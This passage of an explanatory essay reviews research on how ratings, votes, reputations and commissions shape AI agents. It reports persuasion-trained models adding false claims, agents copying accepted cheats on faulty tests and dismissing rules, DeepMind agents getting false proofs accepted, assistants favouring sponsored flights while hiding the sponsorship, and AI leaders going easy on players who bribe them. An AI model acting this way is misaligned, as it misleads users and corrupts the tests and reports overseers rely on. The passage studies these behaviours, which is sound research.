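| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. Some of the falsehoods were small. A pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which was a made-up detail, and a post about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78.

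The paper's summary makes the trade-off look more dramatic. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are differences in win rates, so the 6.3% is not an increase in actual sales. The 188.6% rise in disinformation amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. The two sales figures also come from different versions of the training, and the summary's election figures combine one model's gain with the other model's disinformation.

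It is also unclear how much the falsehoods helped the models win. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou found that real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but this doesn't show that false claims were the reason. The experiment is reasonable evidence that rewarding popularity often makes a model less truthful, but weak evidence that it necessarily does.

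Later experiments with stronger training have found larger effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models were rewarded almost entirely for how much they increased a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a sceptical juror, the smaller model's average increase went from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so inventions were much easier to identify than in a political speech.

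Not all of these inventions were lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, and found that training had made the models worse at telling. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief. The reward didn't depend on whether the model persuaded the juror with the evidence or with something made up.

The evidence from bargaining and business is mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training a model to maximise its own gains in negotiations made it less honest, even though deception was not part of the reward. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear increase in deception after training a model on business outcomes. The estimates rose by up to 8 points, which could have been chance, and the training was limited in scale. The model also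 already deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to, so there was less room for an increase than in El and Zou's experiment, where false claims started at a few per cent.

### Training people to come back

Many companies care most about whether customers return, but this is hard to use as a training reward. A person may read 200 replies before deciding whether to open the app next week, and a single return visit gives little information about which replies mattered. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than heart reactions. Companies therefore tend to reward a quicker signal that correlates with retention.

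Chai, a platform for social chatbots, used conversation behaviour in this way. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' interactions. They used it to reject the chatbot's less engaging replies before users saw them, so the chatbot's weights didn't have to change. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Longer conversations are a plausible sign of success for a companion chatbot, but a poor one for the booking agent, because its conversations can also run long when it fails to find a room.

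Training for retention doesn't have to make a chatbot more harmful. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023) compared two versions of a chatbot, one whose replies had a 50.5% probability of being safe and one at 60%. The safer version kept about 14% more of its users after 30 days. Retention was highest when the probability was roughly 62% to 70%, so a company that cared only about retention would have had a reason to improve safety to that level but no further.

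Recommendation systems have gone further with long-term rewards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest rewards its system for deeper sessions and for getting people to explore new interests, and penalises signs of negative engagement. Engagement and retention improved in live tests. A recommender can only choose among what other people have posted, while a chatbot with the same reward can write whatever makes a particular person likely to come back.

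## Can outside approval shape an agent that is not being trained?

A rating can change what an agent does even if nobody trains on it and the agent's weights stay the same. Software can put the rating into the agent's context or memory, customers can choose agents by reputation, and companies can keep whichever model people like best.

### Ratings in an agent's memory

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, describe an agent before its $t$-th task by a pair $(\theta_{t-1}, M_{t-1})$, its weights and its stored notes. For a task $x_t$ in surroundings $s_t$, its actions $\tau_t$ follow

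$$\tau_t \sim \pi_{\theta_{t-1}}(\cdot \mid x_t, s_t, M_{t-1})$$

A user's feedback can change the agent's weights $\theta$, its notes $M$, or both. If it changes only the notes, the agent can still act differently, because the notes are part of its context.

Even pass-or-fail feedback can be useful to an agent. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent 97 banking tasks with simulated customers, four times each. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a rule to look up later. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory software, and the test favoured the software because the tasks repeated and the feedback was always correct.

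Users' ratings are less reliable. For *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in which an agent's memory held past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that had received good feedback before but was now bad for the user or the business. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the memories, no model chose such actions.

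Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and got a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its behaviour on the test questions suddenly got much worse. This is a single example, but it points to a difference from training, where the learning rate limits how much one rating can change the agent. A note in memory can have its full effect on the next customer. Telling agents to treat their memories as "for reference only" reduced bad choices in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

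Feedback can also change an agent's behaviour within a single task. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), by Jane Pan and colleagues, a language model wrote an essay, the same model with a different prompt scored it and commented on it, and the writer revised the essay with the comments in its context. The model's scores could drift away from those of human judges using the same criteria. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) studied the harmful side effects of such feedback loops. For instance, an agent that posts for a travel site might see that angry posts get more replies, and make the next one angrier.

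Agents that revise code have the same problem. In an earlier version of *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly try to improve programs using feedback from running them. On one benchmark, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the measured score without any gain on the real task, as did 46.8% on another.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

An agent may also read about approval of someone else's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Most of the evidence concerns one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used for the first 14 experiments and 16,129 of the agents.

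Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. In most of these experiments, a program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

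Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Later experiments changed one thing at a time. These results are all for gpt-5.6-luna:

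| Change | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Adding one accepted cheat to the record | 44% → 96% |
| Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheat's author had been penalised | 96% → 68% |
| Adding a note that the test was faulty | 95% → 81% |
| Adding a chat message in which the cheat's author endorsed it | 64% → 63% |
| Adding one honest teammate's warning in the chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% → 15% |

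Warnings were much less effective once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

The effect varied among other models. After one accepted cheat, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

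Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Some of them might have cheated anyway, but it is hard to say how many because the experiment had no comparison group of agents that hadn't seen a cheat. In Vaid's other experiments, between 0% and 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated without seeing one, depending largely on what the instructions said about acceptance.

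The habit carried over to new tasks mainly while the first task was still in the agent's context. When two problems followed each other in one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which a single planted cheater led 30% of agents to cheat within a few rounds. All 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

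### Reward or imitation?

An agent may copy an accepted cheat to get its own work accepted, because it takes the acceptance as a sign that the rule isn't serious, or because no other code in the record passes the tests.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because agents working alone with no cheat to copy still cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading the sentence about acceptance. Team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. But cheating also spread without any approval. In the large networks, where no code had a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

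The audit result is the hardest one to explain by reward. Even though the record showed that the cheat's author had been penalised, 68% of agents copied the cheat. An agent that mainly wanted approval should have been more careful. But agents could run the visible tests themselves and see their own cheat pass, so they may have expected acceptance despite their teammate's penalty.

Vaid thinks the label acts as permission, though the record also shows agents how to cheat. Agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning. The note about the faulty test also fits this view. It left both the cheat and its acceptance in the record, so an agent that was only imitating the record or only seeking approval should have ignored the note, but it cut cheating by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%. Approval probably worked mostly as information about what the team allowed. A more direct test would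 keep the record the same and vary whether anyone will grade the agent's own work. If agents cheated less when they expected no grade, they were probably working for the grade.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how a teammate's words alone influence agents. They gave 1,260 agents from seven models similar impossible tasks and had a scripted teammate post a message. When the teammate said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate rose to 66.2% when the teammate said that it had cheated and that everyone did, and fell to 55.7% when the teammate said that it had reported the problem.

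Individual models varied widely around these averages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate rose from 78.3% to 98.3% after the cheating message and fell to 45.0% after the honest one. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, without reading the messages. Every agent was told in its instructions that its task would be accepted when all tests passed, which may be one reason so many cheated even when the teammate was silent.

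In a Google DeepMind study, agents cheated without anyone having planted the behaviour. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent working on mathematics problems found a way to get false proofs accepted. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found the method. Of the agents, 9% dismissed the rules outright, 5% cheated after first refusing, 24% reported the cheating, and 62% never noticed it.

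Some of the agents that changed their minds had concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. The newsletter Import AI (2026) adds that others gave in after seeing that following the rules wasted computing time while cheats "swept the leaderboard". The behaviour of this second group looks more like a response to reward than anything in Vaid's experiments, although the evidence for it is the agents' own written reasoning.

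### What a good name is worth

On a marketplace, approval builds a reputation that attracts customers. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that decides each period whether to work honestly or run off with its customers' money and start again from a worse position.

Suppose a booking agent trades under its own name and handles travellers' payments. In the example below, the fee, the share the agent can steal and the relative cost of a new identity are the model's baseline values. The other figures are invented.

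| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ and $M$ | The agent's average rating, and how long a record supports it (both from 0 to 1) | Held fixed |
| $v(F,M)$ | Business that customers entrust to it each month | €800 |
| $f$ | Share it earns as a fee if honest | 6% |
| $\theta$ | Share it can steal | 70% |
| $\beta$ | What €1 next month is worth to it today | €0.95 |
| $\kappa^R$ | Cost of starting again | €50 |
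| $v_{\text{reset}}$ | Monthly business under a new name | €40 |

If the agent stays honest for good, it earns €48 a month, which is worth

$$\frac{f\,v}{1-\beta} = \frac{48}{0.05} = €960$$

If it steals once and then works honestly under a new name, it gets

$$\theta v - \kappa^R + \frac{\beta f\,v_{\text{reset}}}{1-\beta} = 560 - 50 + 45.60 = €555.60$$

So honesty pays better, and the agent's good name is enough to keep it honest.

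Now suppose that a new identity is free. The agent can steal €560, take a new name, steal 70% of the €40 that the new name attracts, and do the same every month:

$$\theta v + \frac{\beta\theta\,v_{\text{reset}}}{1-\beta} = 560 + 532 = €1{,}092$$

Stealing now pays better, even though each new name attracts only a twentieth of the old business. With these numbers, the deterrent fails whenever a new name costs less than €6.60.

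In the full model, good service gradually improves the rating, and steady work lengthens the record. Losing an old name matters less if a new one can win trust quickly. Even so, Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a cheat to start from nothing generally deters cheating better than letting it continue with a damaged rating, because the old name still has a long record that brings in business.

A better reputation can make cheating more tempting. In the example, an extra €100 of monthly business adds €70 to what the agent can steal now and €120 to the value of staying honest. But if the agent values €1 next month at only €0.90, the €120 falls to €60. Since that is less than the extra €70 it can steal, the agent has more to gain from cheating as customers trust it with more business.

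The model also allows for a deposit, $\kappa^S$, which the agent loses if it cheats. A deposit of 30% of the business would reduce the value of repeated stealing from €1,092 to €624, ignoring the cost of tying up the money. In the model, that cost also leads honest agents to put less effort into their work as the deposit grows.

Gatta and colleagues had in mind real systems such as ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. It gives agents public identities and lets customers attach ratings to them, but doesn't tie an identity to a verified person. However, their results come from theory and computation, with no data on how agents behave in such markets.

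The model also assumes that the agent cares about its future income. This assumption fits an agent told to maximise profit, or a persistent one that has to earn its own resources. For most current agents, the owner would do this calculation, keep the money and register the new name.

### Selection by votes and rankings

Selection can change which agents are in use even if no agent or owner makes such a calculation. Suppose travellers start out evenly divided between two versions of the booking agent. One tells people that a tight connection will be fine, and 90% of its users return after each trip. The other warns them about the connection, and 80% return. After six trips, the reassuring version has about two-thirds of the remaining travellers, because $(0.9/0.8)^6 \approx 2$.

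Developers use public votes to choose between models in much the same way. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a person enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The votes determine a public ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these comparisons across 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

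Publishing the best of 27 scores raises the result partly through luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes a gap between scores of 1069 and 1054 for the same model to statistical noise. A company with many attempts can exploit noise of that size.

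Luck improves a model's ranking without changing how models behave. But if the 27 versions behave differently, the company is also choosing the version whose behaviour voters like best, and it may then release that version to everyone.

Votes can also affect training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test based on Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but the private testing is not in dispute. LMArena replied that any company could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed.

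The Decoder reports that LMArena also defended the practice, calling it "a positive thing" to help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". That is reasonable if people vote for better answers. But voters, like the users who rated GPT-4o, can only judge what they see in an answer, and may prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know".

Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its April 2026 policy, it has kept a public log of changes to its methods since July 2025 and now publicly lists retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena dropped 205 models without notice. A company that gives Arena early access to a model must also confirm in writing that it will release that same model.

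Arena has not adopted a strict limit on private versions or a ban on withholding scores, two of the main changes Singh and colleagues wanted. Companies can still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before testing ends. If they later release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes should remove much of the luck from the score, but the company will already have chosen the version that voters preferred.

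## What happens when several parties reward the same agent?

The traveller, the travel site and the hotel can each reward the booking agent for what it does, and they don't want the same things. Economists study such conflicts in principal-agent theory, where an "agent" is anyone who acts on someone else's behalf, such as an estate agent or a factory manager. Economists' models predict the combined effect of competing rewards, but they assume that the agent wants the rewards, which is fairly safe to assume about people and much less so about AI.

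### Effort that nobody sees

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analysed a worker whose employer can see the result of the work but not the effort behind it. Pay therefore has to depend on the result, which reflects luck as well as effort. The worker makes all the extra effort but gets only part of the benefit, a problem economists call moral hazard.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could see the effort, a fixed fee for a proper job would be best. Since the owner sees only the running time, the fee has to rise with it. This gives the repairman a reason to work, but it also makes his income depend on luck, which he dislikes. In the numerical version, the best available contract gets half as much effort from him as the owner would get if effort were visible. Holmstrom proved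 that any extra information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

The booking agent's hidden effort is its search, because a traveller who receives one suggestion can't tell whether the agent compared 50 hotels or two. According to the theory, even a partial record of the search is valuable. The travel site can easily keep one because its own software runs the agent's tools.

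The rest of the theory applies less well to language models. The repairman dislikes both effort and risk, and Holmstrom notes that the problem can be avoided if the worker doesn't mind risk. There is no particular reason to think a language model minds either. It may still search too little, but the more likely cause is that training rewarded short searches or that the site limits how much computing it can use.

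### Work that nobody measures

In many jobs, only part of the work is easy to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on test scores. These teachers may work harder, but they may also neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

In a simple version of the model, the agent spends time $t_1$ on the measured task and $t_2$ on the unmeasured one. It receives a fixed wage $\beta$ plus $\alpha$ for each minute of measured work, and the cost of working, $C$, depends only on the total time:

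$$\beta + \alpha t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

Moving a minute from the second task to the first is no harder for the agent and adds $\alpha$ to its pay. So with any bonus, however small, the agent will spend all its time on the measured task. With no bonus, it has no reason to prefer either task and can divide its time as the employer asks. A fixed wage can therefore be best even when the employer can measure one of the tasks very well.

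The booking agent's completed bookings are easy to count, but how well the hotel suits the customer is hard to measure. The model predicts that rewarding bookings will make the agent's advice worse, even if nobody wants that. A fixed wage only makes sense if the worker does a decent job without a bonus. Current AI models seem to meet this condition, since promises of pay hardly changed their accuracy.

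Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why a firm may forbid its salespeople to sell other companies' products on commission. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for competing tasks. Removing those rewards is usually better when the task is hard to measure. The quality of travel advice is hard to measure, so their theory implies that it is better to keep commissions away from the agent than to try to outbid them with a bonus for good advice.

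They also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) similarly distinguishes a general assistant, which should help a buyer decide, from a brand's representative, which should help the merchant sell. The two will often agree if the product suits the buyer, but may give different advice if it doesn't. Splitting the job is much cheaper with software than with staff, since the site can run two agents with different instructions.

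### Several bidders for one decision

Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, studied what happens when several parties pay the same decision-maker. Their examples include diners who tip a waiter for faster service and firms that pay officials kickbacks for licences. Each party $i$ offers a payment $f_i(s)$ for every action $s$ that the decision-maker might take. The decision-maker then picks the action that maximises

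$$\sum_i f_i(s) - d(s)$$

where $d(s)$ is the action's cost to the decision-maker, expressed in money.

If every bidder's offers reflect how much it prefers one action to another, the decision-maker picks the action with the greatest total value to the bidders, minus its own cost. But other outcomes are possible. In one example, two bidders want an object that can be divided into two pieces. Giving each bidder the piece it values more would create a total value of 12. If both bid only for the whole object, one of them gets all of it, for a value of 8, and neither can gain by being the only one to bid for a single piece.

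The favourable result also takes into account only the interests of parties who can pay the agent. Suppose a booking is worth 4 to hotel A and 6 to hotel B, and a stay at A is worth 3 more to the traveller than a stay at B. If all three can pay the agent, A and the traveller can together offer up to 7, which is more than the 6 B would be willing to pay. If only the hotels can pay and the agent cares only about money, B wins by offering slightly more than 4. In practice, a traveller rarely knows what the hotels are offering.

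*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several principals who reward one agent whose actions they cannot observe. The agent cares only about its total pay, so each principal can cancel out the others' offers and substitute its own incentive. The principals get the agent's action as cheaply as possible, but it may be the wrong action. They generally do worse by acting separately than by cooperating, unless cooperation would have completely solved the problem of hidden actions. If an AI agent weighs all its rewards together, a bonus for honest advice may outweigh a hotel's current commission but be too small once the hotel doubles that commission.

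### What a commission can buy

A commission works like the bribe in the earlier example, except that the money may go to the travel site instead of the agent. Suppose hotel A is worth 10 to the traveller, while hotel B is worth 7 and pays a commission of $c$. An agent that gives commissions a weight of $k$ picks B when $7 + kc > 10$, or $kc > 3$. For the agent to pick B, the commission must be above 6 if $k = 0.5$ and above 30 if $k = 0.1$, while no commission is large enough if $k = 0$.

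The traveller loses 3 whenever the agent picks B, whatever the size of the commission. Hotel A can also pay a commission, and then only the difference between the two commissions matters. If $k = 0.5$ and B pays 8, A has to pay at least 2 to keep a booking it would have got for free if neither hotel had paid.

### Who sets $k$?

The developer's training gives a model some tendency to side with the user or with the business that deploys it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged each model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission, but let it decide. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price.

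Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Since the models received the same instructions, these differences probably come mostly from training. The models seldom lied about the flights, but when they brought up a sponsored alternative, they often left out the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, so a model that rarely favours a sponsor may still fail to disclose the sponsorship. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since replaced all three.

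In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. This figure depends heavily on which AI judge classified the replies. Two other judges gave rates of 65% and 71% for the same replies.

Maier and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 Turbo the size of the commission and the user's wealth. The table gives the share of trials in which it recommended the sponsored flight:

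| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The user's wealth had a very large effect on the agent's recommendations, while the commission had almost no effect. These results don't fit the formula $kc > 3$. At the main experiment's prices, the sponsored flight cost the user $500 to $1,000 more and earned the site at most $15 at a 1% commission, compared with at least $240 at 20%. An agent with $k = 10$ that counts each dollar the user loses as one dollar would always refuse the sponsored flight at 1% and always recommend it at 20%.

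GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved more as if the instruction had added a fixed bonus to every sponsored flight, which outweighed the extra cost if the user could afford it. Wu and colleagues had found the same contrast between the effects of the user's wealth and the size of the commission. An airline that doubled its commission would therefore gain little directly from such a model, and would gain more by persuading the travel site to list it as a sponsor.

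Operators can also use clearer instructions to change how much weight an agent gives each party, but the effect is limited. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. When they told it to serve only the website, the rate barely changed, rising to 47%.

Users had more success when they asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. The rate fell to 1% in the open-weight models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the request also told the model which flight to choose. A request that left out the table, asked for the cheapest acceptable flight and told the model not to discuss sponsorship worked nearly as well in the open-weight models (2.4%).

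Comparison tables are less help to someone who shouldn't buy the product at all. In another test, the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, and the user was in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned such loans in all 200 trials, but the count included any mention, even a warning. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, though 30 replies are too few to establish that. Using a different method, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans 71% of the time.

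The model itself received nothing in any of these tests. It was following an operator's suggestion, so a high rate of sponsored recommendations shows how far the model defers to the operator, not how strongly it responds to being paid.

### Steering an agent that ignores commissions

A site can get hotel B booked even if $k = 0$, because the agent can only compare what it is shown. The simplest method is to leave A out of the search results. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a less obvious one, in which the platform chooses the questions the assistant asks. Suppose hotel B has a pool and hotel A is quiet. The site asks whether the traveller would like a pool, and the traveller truthfully says yes. Nobody asks about noise, which matters more to the traveller. The agent might then estimate B's value at 9 and A's at 8, and pick B for that reason. Telling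 it to ignore commissions wouldn't help, because it had no information about them.

Online shops can also exploit the way an agent searches. *CAVEAT* (2026) keeps the user's best choice fixed while changing a simulated shop's incentives, and measures whether the agent still buys the right product. The shops use tactics such as drip pricing (revealing fees late in the purchase). Among other failures, *CAVEAT* finds that agents stop searching too early. Advertisers may also reach agents through their tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that supply agents with both tools and advertising.

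People may not correct a biased recommendation. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or a conversational agent. A random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Persuasion by the agent nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, compared with ordinary search placement. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, better books can't explain the difference.

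### How much is a traveller's hour worth?

The 3 in $kc > 3$ is the agent's estimate of what the traveller loses by staying at hotel B, and it can be wrong. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to decide on a user's behalf whether to accept an inconvenience for money. The inconveniences were waiting for an appointment, walking to another location, waiting for food and receiving a painful electric shock. They varied the payment, asked each question five times, and estimated the payment at which a model would accept half the time.

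The minimum payment for which a model would make the user wait an hour ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At €5, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek would usually make the user wait, Claude and Mixtral would usually refuse, and GPT-4o would accept about half the time. For giving the user a shock at half of their pain tolerance, the minimum was about €1 for Llama and €149 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral refused any sum up to €1,000.

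No single price is correct, because the prompt gave no information about the user's income or preferences. But the same model's price also changed for poor reasons. Mixtral's price for the hour fell from €7.95 to €0.55 when it had to reason before answering. Llama's price was €0.96 in English and more than €1,000 in Chinese. Most of the models sometimes turned down money that came with no inconvenience, and when asked why, they often called the offer suspicious.

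The user received all the money here, so the experiment doesn't measure $k$. But it suggests that an agent's resistance to commissions could depend on the wording of a request. If a different phrasing reduces the estimated loss from 3 to 0.3, an agent with $k = 0.5$ will accept a commission of 0.7 that it would otherwise have rejected. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

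### The agent's money or the provider's?

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that economists should model AI agents as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of doing the work. They acknowledge that this partly conflates agents with their providers. Providers are mostly companies that want profit, and agents may share that goal by design or because they picked it up in training.

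Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's preliminary evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had become worse at complex engineering. Its creator attributed this to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that thinking less saves the provider money. But Anthropic made both changes, so this is evidence about the provider and doesn't show that Claude was trying to save it money.

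The distinction determines whom it makes sense to pay. A travel site that wants commissions can give its agent a positive $k$ or arrange the search results in B's favour, and a better contract could persuade the site to change this. Offering the agent money achieves nothing if its own $k$ is zero.

The model is useful as a theory of providers. A provider that charges by the token earns more from long answers, while one that charges a flat subscription profits more from answers that are cheap to produce. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen would prefer payment by results. They describe a contract for a service that secretly chooses which of three language models answers a request. The contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks and $0.47 for a short answer that passes an inspection. Length is only a rough indication of which model wrote the answer, but Holmstrom's result implies that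 even a rough indication helps. Using data on past answers, they calculated that the user's expected benefit would be 14% higher than under the best simpler contract they considered. The calculation assumes that the service maximises profit, so it doesn't show that an AI system would respond to the payments.

They also call the assumption of rational agents "future-proof", because agents will become more rational over time. That seems right, but it doesn't seem to follow that agents will care more about money. A more rational agent is better at pursuing whatever goal it has, so a booking agent that only wants to find good rooms would get better at seeing through hotel B's offer.

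### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Employees have a positive $k$ before anyone gives them an instruction because they need wages to live on, a need the booking agent does not have.

An employer has to take a worker's aims largely as given and use pay to align them with its own. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if the worker and employer already share the same objective, the best bonus is zero. A developer writes the AI agent's objective, so it can try to create that situation directly. If it fails, the cause is a mistake in the objective or the training, which a higher payment to the agent won't necessarily correct.

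It also matters whether the agents are copies of one another. Suppose human travel agents have values of $k$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because some are more scrupulous than others, raising the commission from 5 to 7 increases the share who pick hotel B from 40% to about 57%. A thousand copies of an AI agent with $k = 0.5$ would all refuse 5 and accept 7. Real models are less predictable than this, but if an offer works on one copy, the hotel can expect it to work on many.

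The law also treats human and AI agents differently. Some human agents have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in a client's best interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that this duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. The companies behind an AI agent may have legal duties of their own, but the agent itself has no professional licence that could be revoked.

### A bribery game between AI agents

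The comparison with people works better when someone tells an agent to earn money for itself. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) gave agents this goal in 4,320 games, half with GPT-5.6 Luna and half with Claude Haiku 5.5. Five players, normally all the same model, played for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool gave every player 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the game. A contribution therefore increased the group's total but returned less to the contributor than they put in.

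One player was the leader and could fine the others. In some games, players could also offer the leader private payments. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the player who made it.

The instructions told all the players to maximise their own final points. Some leaders received only this instruction. Others were also told to maximise the group's earnings, and a third set had to put the group first if the two aims conflicted. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna when the payments were private:

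| Leader's aim | Average fine for contributing nothing, without an offer | With an offer | Change in group earnings when the game allowed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 7.7 | 1.8 | −8.4% |
| Own points and the group's | 2.1 | 0.4 | −5.9% |
| The group's points first | 2.3 | 0.7 | −5.5% |

Even leaders instructed to put the group first were much more lenient towards players who offered to pay. The difference in fines is only a correlation, since players chose when to offer and may have offered when they expected leniency. The fall in group earnings is stronger evidence, because the experimenters decided which games allowed payments.

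A small bribe may have been enough because the leader lost so little by being lenient. Fines didn't bring the leader any points and could only help if players contributed more later, while a payment arrived at once. In some games, Baltaji and Varshney replaced one player with a program that never contributed and offered the leader one point per round. The earnings of the GPT groups fell by a further 15% to 19%. Most of this drop came from the missing contribution, but 2 to 9 percentage points came from changes in how the others behaved.

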